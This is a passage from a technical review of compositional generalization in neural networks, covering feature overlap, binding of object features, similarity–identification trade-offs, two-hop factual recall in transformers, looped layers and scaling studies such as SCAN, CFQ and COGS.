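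An and Du then trained matching models, with the same five seeds and noise levels, and added the homomorphism error to the training loss. This lowered the homomorphism error (p = 0.0001) and raised accuracy (p = 0.023). They show the size of the accuracy gain only in a graph.

Three features of the design limit what follows for overlap:

- The penalty says nothing about angles. "Jump" and "twice" can have any cosine and still combine predictably.
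- As An and Du define it, the vector for "jump twice" is just the average of the vectors for its two words. An auxiliary network that averaged its inputs would make no error, whatever code the transformer used. The transformer could also lower the error by shrinking its activations.
- The training commands in the noise experiments contained at most two actions, and the test commands contained 5 to 12. The test therefore measures generalization to greater length at least as much as recombination.

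Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, came closer to changing overlap itself. They inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, penalized the squared inner products between its feature directions, and fine-tuned the language model around it. Reducing overlap gave edits to features fewer side effects. For example, when they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the arithmetic problem it had been given.

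Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly with the strength of the penalty. If overlap were a major cause of errors on ordinary problems, a stronger penalty might have improved accuracy. But Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the model on variants of GSM8K's training problems and withheld no particular combinations of concepts, so we can't tell from this result whether less overlap would help with new combinations.

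Assigning overlap at random would test whether it causes these failures. Researchers could train small transformers on a language like SCAN, withhold a set of word pairs, and add a penalty that holds the cosine for each withheld pair at a randomly chosen value, such as 0 or 0.6, while keeping the data and width fixed. Random assignment would break the usual connection between overlap and similar meaning or frequency. If the pairs assigned 0.6 failed more often, even though the model handled each word equally well in familiar combinations, overlap would be the cause.

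Changing the angles in a trained model would be less informative, because its later layers have learned to use the old directions and might fail after any change. To connect the result to storage, researchers could also let training set the angles, give models of the same width increasing numbers of unrelated features to store, and measure whether the angles within the withheld pairs shrink and the models begin to fail on those pairs.

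## Limits on handling several objects at once

Objects can interfere even when their features don't overlap, because a layer can fail to represent which colour goes with which shape. Such confusions become more likely as objects are added, because more of them share parts. Some psychologists think the same problem explains why people, who know tens of thousands of words, can keep only a few new things in mind at once.

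### Why people can hold so little

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noticed similar limits in experiments that seemed to have little in common. People could repeat about seven random digits. They could learn to identify only about six equally likely tones by rank, or about 2.5 bits of information. They could judge the number of dots in a display at a glance only up to about six. Miller suspected that the similarity was a coincidence. Later experiments put the limits for dots and for remembering coloured shapes closer to three or four.

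Frankland, Webb and colleagues, in *No Coincidence, George*, argue that this is no coincidence. All these tasks use unfamiliar combinations, such as coloured squares in random places, so people have to represent them with codes that generalize. Such codes reuse the same parts for many items and give similar values similar codes, so what someone learns about red berries carries over to orange ones. But the tasks measure how well people tell the items apart, which both properties make harder. A separate code for every combination would avoid this interference, but people would have to learn each combination first. An early version of the paper called this trade-off the "curse of compositionality", and the current version calls it the "curse of generalization".

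Similarity alone can be very costly. Suppose 1,000 items each have a code of 1,000 bits. If the codes don't have to reflect any similarity, every pair can differ in about 500 bits. If the codes instead place the items evenly along a line, neighbours differ in only one bit, and a single error turns one item into another. (Frankland and colleagues put the first figure at about 991, using a bound that binary codes can't reach.)

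Their abstract model has items with two properties, each with 256 possible values. The model stores each item as a joined pair, so the values can't be mismatched. Given one property of a stored item, it must output the other. When every value is fully distinct, the model recovers all 8 bits needed to pick out one of 256 stored items. As neighbouring values become more similar, this falls to about 3 bits or less, however many items are stored. Correct binding therefore doesn't remove the limit if the values are easy to confuse.

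Frankland and colleagues also built a neural network that stores items by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. They based its codes for position, colour and pitch on measurements of how finely people can discriminate them. The network recalled three or four coloured squares almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell quickly with more. Its capacity for identifying tones was about 2.5 bits, and it counted reliably up to about three dots. The same design therefore reproduces three human limits. However, this type of memory can hold only a limited number of patterns per unit, even when the patterns are unrelated, so the limits also depend on how many units the codes use.

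The account also explains why practice helps. Repeated experience can give a frequent combination its own code, as when someone remembers a string of digits as a familiar date. People have learned to recall 100 random digits by recoding them this way. For new combinations, Frankland and colleagues think the main remedy is to process items one after another, which takes longer.

### The trade-off between similarity and identification

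Nurisso and colleagues turned this idea into formulas for their similarity and identification tasks. The model receives *n* items and must pick either the one closest to a random probe (similarity) or the one that the probe copies (identification).

The model compares the probe with each item and chooses an item with probability proportional to its similarity. Because resolution is finite, items beyond a certain distance all seem equally unlike the probe. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 within that distance and 0 beyond it. If every item scores 0, the model picks one at random. Let *b* be the share of the space within that distance of the probe, and assume that *b* is the same wherever the probe lies (a homogeneous space).

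With two items, identification can go wrong only if the other item is also close to the probe, which happens with probability *b*. The model then has to choose between two equal scores and is right half the time, so

p_I = 1 − b/2

In the similarity task, the model is certain to be right when exactly one item is close to the probe. This has probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise both score 1 or both score 0, and the model is right half the time. Together this gives

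p_S = ½ + b − b²

At *b* = 0 the model identifies every item but scores only 50% on similarity, which is chance. At *b* = ½ it scores 75% on both tasks, which is its maximum for similarity. Above ½ both scores fall because too many items look alike. There is therefore a tradeoff between the two tasks only when *b* is between 0 and ½.

With *n* items, some number of the others will be close to the probe, and the model guesses among those and the right one. Averaging over how many there are gives

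p_I = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

| Items | Guessing | b = 0.1 | b = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 86% | 47% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

For large *n* the formula approaches 1/(bn). At *b* = ½ this is twice the success rate of random guessing, since the model can rule out about half the items and must guess among the rest. Identifying one of ten items 90% of the time requires a *b* of about 0.024, where the two-item similarity score is only 52%.

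### Tests on trained networks

Nurisso and colleagues first tested a small ReLU network, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 50 items in 10 dimensions. When they trained it only to reconstruct its input, its identification score improved but its similarity score didn't. When they trained it on the similarity task, with the items arranged in a circle, both scores rose at first, then identification kept rising while similarity fell, roughly along a curve like the one the theory predicts. The finite resolution emerged during training because the network gave distant items negative inner products, which the ReLU set to zero.

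They also fine-tuned a convolutional network on photographs of 200 bird species. For identification, the network had to match a photograph to one of two species. For similarity, it had to say which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative. Giving the similarity goal more weight in training generally improved similarity and reduced identification. Some trade-off is unsurprising when one training objective divides its weight between two goals. But with one setting of the distance that counted as similar, both scores were better than those of a network trained for identification alone.

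The last test used two vision-language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model received an image with 4 to 12 coloured squares, then a single square, and had to find its match in the first image. Accuracy fell as the number of squares grew. The *n*-item formula fitted this decline, but the researchers chose *b* to match the data, and many declining curves would fit about as well. The scores the models gave to wrong answers are better evidence for finite resolution, because they levelled off once the colours were different enough. Gemma's scores dropped almost in a step, while Qwen's declined gradually.

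### Is the limit universal?

The formulas that Nurisso and colleagues call universal laws hold for any homogeneous space, whether the items are colours on a wheel or points on a sphere. If some regions are more crowded than others, similarity scores fall below the curve. The formulas also depend strongly on the similarity function and the choice rule.

Suppose similarity falls steadily with distance instead of dropping in one step. For a circle, Nurisso and colleagues derive

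p_S = ½ + b − 0.81b² and p_I = 1 − 0.31b

A model with a similarity score of 75% now identifies 89% of items, up from 75%. This version fitted the small ReLU network well, while the step version fitted it only roughly.

Changing the choice rule matters more. If the model always picks the item most similar to the probe, and similarity falls steadily with distance, identification is perfect for every *b*, because nothing is as similar to the probe as its own copy. Similarity judgements then fail only when both items are out of range, so a larger *b* improves them without harming identification. The trade-off disappears unless noise makes small differences in similarity undetectable.

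Transformers are somewhere between these two rules. Their attention divides its weight in proportion to exponentials of similarity scores, so scaling up the scores concentrates the weight on the best match. Suppose the target is a green T among 49 distractor letters, each of which is either green or a T, but not both. Each object's score is the number of features it shares with the target. The target gets 2.7 times the weight of each distractor, but the distractors together get 18 times the weight of the target. If all the scores are five times as large, the target gets 75% of the total weight.

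The limit is therefore better understood as a consequence of noise and limited precision, whose effects a network can reduce. In the calculation for random vectors, similar fillers could be told apart as reliably as dissimilar ones if the vectors had enough dimensions. The small ReLU network also identified items better when Nurisso and colleagues gave it more dimensions. In this respect, storage capacity and generalization support each other, since a wider layer can use codes that are more alike and still tell them apart.

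Some of the group's own results are hard to reconcile with a steep universal decline. The group gave three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters lists of up to 100 people and their birth years, then asked who was born in a particular year. Identification fell only slowly as the lists grew. Qwen2.5-7B also did fairly well on the similarity task with short lists, which requires a sizeable *b*, but even *b* = 0.1 predicts only 10% identification for 100 people. The decline is probably slow because a transformer keeps separate activations for each person's words instead of squeezing the whole list into one vector, so it can look for an exact match.

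The theory also treats each item as a single point and leaves out items built from parts, as Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge. It explains why a model might confuse red with orange, but not why it might report a red circle when the page has a red square and a blue circle.

### Vision-language models in 2024 and 2026

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of confusion in GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, the leading models of the time. They took their tasks from research on human vision.

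In the easier search task, the models found a green circle among up to 50 red circles with perfect accuracy. In the harder task, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so no single feature identified it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. People show a similar pattern when they have to answer too quickly to examine the objects one by one.

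In the counting task, the models were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem. But identical objects have no differing colours or shapes to mix up, so the result fits better with the idea that similar items are hard to keep apart.

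A third task tested binding more directly. The models had to list the objects in a scene, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features of these objects might report a yellow X. Campbell and colleagues counted how many groups of three objects in each scene could lead to this mistake. Models made more errors in scenes with more of these groups, and also in scenes with more objects.

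In the analogy task, the models were given a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, for example "same shape, different colour". The researchers either put all three pairs in one image or gave each pair its own image. They also asked the models to name all the features of the objects.

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | Naming all features, one image | Naming all features, separate images |
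|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting the image improved GPT-4v's performance on both tasks, which suggests that crowding caused many of its errors. Gemini, however, named every feature correctly and still did little better than chance on the analogies, even with separate images, so its errors there probably came from the reasoning. Two of the four models had almost no trouble with the task even in 2024.

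*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in more recent open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what the larger models can do. But researchers can examine the open models' activations, which wasn't possible with the commercial models of 2024.

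Campbell and colleagues argued that binding errors imply a code built from shared parts, because a separate code for each combination would not produce them. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-VL, using images of single coloured letters. A code built from parts should make a red L more similar to a red T than to a blue T, whereas a separate code for each combination should make all pairs equally different. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. In search tasks, its attention also went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

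### Processing one object at a time

A network can avoid much of the interference by dealing with one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to do this by "pointing", which means writing down the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn before answering. They compared these models with others trained to answer directly.

In the search task, each training image had 50 letters, with either one target or none, and the test images had between 1 and 50 targets. The test targets were pairings of colour and letter that had not been targets in training. Both the direct and pointing versions of Qwen2.5-VL were almost perfect with one target, but only the pointing version also succeeded with more. Extra targets should make the task easier, so the direct version had probably learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

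The counting results were similar. The researchers trained the models on images with up to 10 objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The pointing version generalized well, while the direct version fell to 0%. This comparison is less convincing as evidence about binding, because the direct version had never given an answer above 10 in training and may have stopped producing such answers. The pointing version numbers the objects as it lists them, so it can copy the last number. On photographs, both versions did poorly even with counts they had seen in training, although the pointing version still generalized better.

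Writing coordinates doesn't guarantee that a model attends to the objects separately, so the researchers also examined Molmo-7B, which was trained to point. Its attention focused on one object at a time, most clearly in layer 19. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the list, the model tended to write the later object's coordinates and continue from there, skipping the objects in between. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model did not recount everything from that point. Attention therefore helps control the pointing, and the model keeps some record of which objects it has covered.

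Describing objects in words may not be enough. Campbell and colleagues asked their models to describe each object before answering, and the models still failed on crowded images. Pointing adds a location, which may help the model distinguish objects that look alike. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained their models on the task.

Processing objects one by one reduces interference without giving up generalization, because it keeps the shared code. It takes more time, since the number of steps grows with the number of objects. It also has to store the results somewhere, and pointing stores them in the written text. The training method needs example traces for every task, which Haputhanthri and colleagues think is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks.

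### Tagging objects with identifiers

A network can also handle several objects at once if it marks which features belong to which object. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways transformers might do this.

The simplest is to give each object a "slot". The network multiplies each object's vector by a different fixed matrix and adds the results:

r = Ax + By

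Exchanging x and y now changes the sum. If A and B are random rotations, the directions for "red" in the first slot and "red" in the second are nearly perpendicular, so a later layer can read each separately. This is a special case of a compressed tensor product. Attention layers do something similar when they copy information from one word to another, although their matrices don't necessarily keep the slots as well separated.

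Slots use up capacity because every feature needs a direction for each slot. With random directions, 4,096 dimensions and ten features per object, the typical reading error rises from about 0.05 for one object to 0.22 for twenty. Slots can also hinder generalization, because a readout trained to recognise "red" only in the first slot won't respond to it in the second unless the network learns how the two directions are related.

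Transformers have another option, because they keep a separate vector for each word or image patch and can link two vectors by giving them matching tags. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence for such tags, which they call binding IDs. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the activations for "Alice" and "Paris" carry one ID as well as their meanings, and those for "Bob" and "Rome" carry another. To answer where Alice lives, the model finds the place with the same ID as Alice. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations for the two places, the model still paired each place with its original person, so it was not relying on where the places appeared in the text.

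Tags ease the conflict between similarity and identification by handling identification separately. The code for "Paris" can then resemble the code for "Rome", so what the model learns about one city can carry over to the other. The tags don't have to reflect similarity, so they can be as different as possible. Since a tag doesn't depend on what it marks, the method should also work for pairs that never occurred together in training.

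Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that vision-language models also use tags that don't depend on an object's content, but base them on its location. They traced the models' binding errors to failures in this system, which suggests that at least some of the errors come from faulty tagging rather than a complete lack of it.

Tags based on position make neighbouring positions easy to confuse if their codes are similar. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found this kind of problem in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Across ten binding tasks, the models could reliably use position to find items near the beginning or end of a text, but position was an imprecise signal in the middle. The models compensated with two more precise signals. One finds an item through the content of its partner, so that "pie" leads back to "Ann" after "Ann loves pie",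 and the other points directly to the item.

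## Facts stored in weights and two-step questions

Tags like these link items that appear in the input, but two-hop questions, such as where Ada's mother was born, often require a model to combine facts stored only in its weights. It must retrieve one fact and use the result, called the bridge entity, to look up the other. This works only if the model can still reach the second fact once it has retrieved the first.

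### Bits per parameter

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that well-trained transformers store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is the best-known estimate of how much weights can hold. They measured how much better a model's answers are than guessing. If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, knowing the right one counts as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of ½ is one bit short of certainty, so it counts as storing about 9 bits.

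Later estimates measure different things, so they don't simply correct the older figure. Morris and colleagues found 3.6 bits for random strings, which a model only has to reproduce, whereas it has to recall a fact about a person to answer a question. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also used random sequences but measured a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a trained model for fine-tuning. On the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter held 2.00 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned sequences.

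The number of bits stored per parameter varies even between similar tasks. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured about 1.6 bits per parameter for simple facts in the main experiments of *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, and close to 2 in earlier runs with other settings. At rates like these, storage limits how many facts a model can memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

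### Three ways to answer

Johnston and colleagues ask how a transformer could answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

A transformer could answer two-step questions, such as "Who is the boss of Bob's mother?", by memorizing every answer separately. It could also store each fact twice, with one copy in earlier layers and another in later layers. It would then find Bob's mother using the earlier copy and her boss using the later one. This approach needs two copies because a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and by the time it has found Bob's mother, the layers with the earlier copy have already run. A network that could run those layers again would need only one copy.

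With 1,000 people and 17 relations, there are 17,000 facts and 289,000 two-hop questions. Picking out one person takes about 10 bits, which gives these totals for the relations alone:

| Method | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | New two-hop questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every question | 2.9 million | 1.4 million | None |
| Store each fact twice | 340,000 | 170,000 | Those whose facts have each occurred in the same position in other two-hop questions |
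| Store each fact once and reuse it | 170,000 | 85,000 | Any whose facts it knows |

In principle, composition cuts the storage 17-fold, but the fixed order of layers reduces the saving to 8.5-fold. The differences grow with longer chains. Three-hop questions would take 49 million bits to memorize, but composing the answers would take 510,000 bits with three copies of each fact and still 170,000 with one.

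*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that as the number of hops increases, the number of layers required grows linearly and the training data required grows exponentially. The linear growth would fit a need for one copy of the facts per hop, but the count of stored bits doesn't predict the exponential growth.

### What small transformers learned

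To find out which method transformers learn, Johnston and colleagues trained Llama-type models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 randomly chosen relations to other people and four properties, such as a birth city. The training data included every fact as a one-hop question, and ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question.

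They withheld seven kinds of two-hop question. One set consisted of individual questions whose parts all occurred in other two-hop questions. The other six removed every two-hop question with a particular component:

- the first person, the first relation, or a pairing of the two
- the bridge person, the attribute asked about, or a pairing of the two

Of the seven sets, the models generalized only to the individual questions. Learning who Bob's mother was from a one-hop question helped only if "Bob's mother" had also begun some two-hop question. Of the three methods, only storing facts twice would produce this result. Models that memorized would fail on all seven sets, and models that reused one copy would succeed on all of them.

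The storage measurements are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence. Johnston and colleagues converted the models' errors into bits under each method. When they assumed that the models stored two copies of the facts, the estimates came close to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as the models ran out of facts to learn. The other two assumptions fitted much worse. But this comparison takes 2 bits per parameter as the limit. If the limit is instead the 1.6 bits the researchers measured on one-hop questions, the models must have stored somewhat less than two full copies.

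Linear probes gave no support for two copies. In the largest model, a probe recovered the bridge person about as well as an arbitrary relation of the first person, with losses of 3.81 and 3.82, compared with 6.47 for an uninformed guess. The bridge was also no easier to recover in models that generalized than in one that memorized. These results don't rule out two lookups, because the bridge could be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

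Some very small models never learned to compose when each person had only four relations and each two-hop question counted 2.5 times as much in training as each one-hop question. With four relations, memorizing takes only twice as much storage as keeping two copies of the facts. The models used up their storage on memorized two-hop answers, learned almost none of the underlying facts and failed on every withheld set. Composing would have needed less storage, but Johnston and colleagues think the models were stuck because, with no room to spare, learning the facts would first have meant losing some memorized answers, which would have raised their training error.

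### Why knowing both facts is not enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, studied the failure by examining the internals of an eight-layer transformer. The training data had 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. Two-hop training questions used 95% of the facts, and the other 5% appeared only individually.

After long training, the model could answer new questions if the second fact had already appeared as a second hop, even if the first fact had appeared only on its own. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance. But Johnston and colleagues found failures when either fact was new to its position. The question format may explain the difference. In the 2026 study, a one-hop question consists of an entity and a relation, and a two-hop question begins the same way, so the model computes the bridge identically for both. Johnston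 and colleagues used English questions, in which the answer comes only after a question mark.

The researchers traced the failure to what the upper layers learn. The model has identified the bridge by layer 5. For a one-hop question, it also has the final answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert that answer into an output word. They are therefore not trained to look up that fact from a bridge. In support of this, a linear map reproduced the upper layers' computation almost perfectly for one-hop questions but less well for two-hop questions.

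The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, with hidden vectors in place of input words. This in effect supplied the second copy of the facts, and accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially even though the training contained no two-hop questions. Such failures come from the order of layers and don't depend on the angles between facts. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, those angles predicted two-hop errors only weakly.

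Facts that a language model learns through fine-tuning are especially hard to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, they failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew before fine-tuning. This may be because a familiar fact is used in many ways in ordinary training text, which could leave a usable copy in later layers.

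Failures on two-hop questions could also have causes other than a missing copy. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three models new first-hop facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models recalled these facts 97–100% of the time and usually gave the second fact correctly, such as who leads Japan. But they answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51–54% for the same questions about their original facts.

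Shi then replaced the activations for "the country she is a citizen of" with those the model produces when it processes "Japan". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to about 55%, roughly the level for the original facts. The second lookup therefore still worked, but fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan" without representing the bridge as Japan. Adding that representation as a training target raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on the two-hop questions to 71%, without two-hop training data or architectural changes.

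### Written steps and looped layers

If a model writes "Bob's mother is Carol" before answering, Carol becomes part of the input, so the next lookup can start at the first layer and use the same copy of the facts. When Johnston and colleagues trained models to write out this step, the models learned more than they could have by storing the facts twice, and came close to the limit for storing them once. The models always generalized to new pairings of bridge person and attribute, but never to first persons withheld from two-hop questions. Results for the other sets varied between runs.

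A looped transformer feeds the output of a stack of layers back into the same stack, so it can reuse its earlier layers without generating any text in between. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each input through its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but needs only the weights of 22.

Looping largely fixed the failure in the August 2026 study. With weights shared between the lower and upper four layers, the model scored 97% on questions whose second fact had never been used in a two-hop question, and 84% when neither fact had. A Llama-type model trained on sentences from Wikidata scored 74% and 62%, respectively. Sharing weights also raised the cosine similarity between the bridge's vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector at layer 1 from about 0 to 0.81, so the lookup received the bridge in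 nearly the same form as an input word.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast. An ordinary eight-layer model never learned to combine two facts that had each appeared only on their own in training, however long it trained. A four-layer block used twice learned to do so in about 7,000 passes through the data, and the same block used four times needed about 2,000. Adding loops after training also let models follow longer chains than those in their training data, but past a certain point more loops made the answers worse.

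Looping doesn't always work this well. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a plain looped transformer was far from perfect, especially on facts that had never been part of a two-hop question. Part of the reason may be that it trained on fewer two-hop questions, about two for each fact used in them, compared with about seven in the study by Kohli and colleagues.

Looped models also have similar capacity to ordinary models with the same number of parameters, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* and find that the amount a model stores affects how many loops it needs before a fact becomes readable. Their eight-loop models needed about four loops to bring out most of the information when they had memorized facts about 20,000 people, and nearly seven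 when they had memorized facts about 100,000.

If the same delay occurs in two-hop questions, storing more facts would leave fewer loops for the second lookup, so capacity would directly conflict with composition. But the delay depends on training. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was available after the first loop.

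They also tested whether looped models use the bridge. In a model trained on longer chains, they replaced the activations representing the current bridge with those for another entity. The later bridges and the final answer changed to match. When the replacement came from a chain that reached the same entity through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. The next lookup therefore depends on the entity and hardly at all on how the model reached it, which is what reusing a stored fact requires.

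### The gap in large models

Large models still show the gap when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested current DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only chains whose facts were all stored in the model's weights. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory and at most 12% of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names, they answered every two-hop question correctly.

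One likely reason for the difference is that every layer can use a fact in the prompt through attention, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models with up to 8 billion parameters short statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", along with Ann's birth year, and asked for Bob's. Before any fine-tuning, the best models were right about half the time when choosing among three years. Adding 500 words or word fragments of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

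The size of the gap also depends on the type of bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best results were about 80% when the bridge was a country and 5% when it was a year.

Newer models are better at answering two-step questions without writing out the intermediate answer. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% when the question was followed by filler, in this case a count from 1 to 300, and 46% without it. Filler gives a model more positions to compute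 in, but it doesn't feed the intermediate answer back into the first layer as writing it out would.

The largest improvement so far came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each and estimated that Astra could manage four or five hops without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question required a model to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to 0%. When the question also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy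 fell to 20%.

Looping may have contributed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that OpenAI used looped layers in part of the model. Subramani suggests that these layers let Astra retrieve facts from early layers more than once, as in the small experiments. But OpenAI hasn't published the architecture, and Raschka thinks better data and training account for most of Astra's overall improvement. Testing the explanation would require comparing two large models with the same data and training, only one of which has looped layers.

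## What scale and training data change

A large language model has wider layers and more weights than a small one, and it has usually trained on more text, which contains more combinations. Each difference could help with new combinations for a different reason, but early benchmark results gave little sign that size alone would be enough.

### From SCAN to models with 540 billion parameters

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on SCAN, the task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When training included "jump" only on its own, the best network got about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right. On commands longer than those in training, the best score was about 21%.

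CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), from 2020, uses more realistic language. A model translates English questions, for instance about films, into database queries. The dataset records which rules generated each question, so training and test sets can be built that use the same rules about equally often but combine them very differently. *-CFQ* (Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues, 2020) reports that with about 100,000 training questions, a transformer's accuracy fell from over 98% on a random split to under 20% when the combinations differed most between the training and test sets.

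They then trained transformers of a fixed size on between 10,000 and nearly 900,000 questions. More questions reduced the errors. But even with the largest training sets, when the combinations in the test questions differed modestly from those in training, the error rate was about ten times that of a random split. They also expanded the language. On random splits, adding 17 grammar rules, nearly all for new sentence constructions, raised the error more than adding 191 rules, nearly all for new vocabulary. New constructions were therefore harder for the model than new vocabulary, though the test questions also changed with the rules.

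In Kim and Linzen's COGS, also from 2020, models must produce the logical form of a sentence, and some test sentences use words in grammatical roles those words never had in training. The models Kim and Linzen trained scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the new ones.

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models would close such gaps, using models with up to 540 billion parameters. Among models with all their weights fine-tuned, larger ones generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. Among models given examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but much smaller fine-tuned models usually still beat them. Larger models were better at the syntax of the output but more prone to some kinds of overfitting.

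Changes in method closed much of the gap. In 2021 Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, such as how it encodes positions and when training stops. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues prompted a language model to break SCAN commands into simpler ones and solve those in order. With 14 examples, the model scored at least 99% on every split, including the length split. Drozdov and colleagues used a similar method to reach 95% on CFQ. These prompting results show that the earlier failures weren't due to a fixed limit on what transformers can store. However, the prompts supply part of the compositional procedure, so the results don't show that the model would have found it unaided.

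### More tasks and larger networks

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) studies scale using artificial tasks built from known parts. In the main family of tasks, each of *m* modules is a matrix of weights. Each task multiplies up to *k* modules by numbers between 0.5 and 1 and adds them to get the weights of a small ReLU network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. A second, ordinary network receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the same output as the small network. In the other family, the modules are preferences, and the trained network must choose the best moves in a grid world for a given mixture of preferences.

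The researchers varied the number of modules from 8 to 32 and how many of them a task could combine, and withheld between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks from training. They generated fresh examples throughout training, so "more data" means more distinct tasks. Networks trained on more tasks did better on the withheld ones. The number of training tasks a network needed to explain 95% of the variance in the correct outputs grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the share needed fell as the total grew. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, even though they had more capacity to memorize. Transformers needed fewer distinct tasks than networks made only of fully connected layers.

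The form of the task description mattered little. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks explained all the variance when the description was a list of the modules or a sentence naming them, and 95–98% when it was a scrambled code or a set of example inputs and outputs.

The choice of training tasks mattered more. Networks failed if one module never appeared in training, and did noticeably worse if a few modules appeared only rarely. They also failed if the modules fell into two groups that never occurred together. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden ReLU units. Modules A and B each give the units the weights 1 and −1, so each module alone outputs |x|. If B's weights were −1 and 1 instead, B alone would still output |x|. But adding the weights of A and B would give 2|x| in the first case and 0 in the second. Training on A and B separately can't determine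 which is right, however many examples or parameters the network has.

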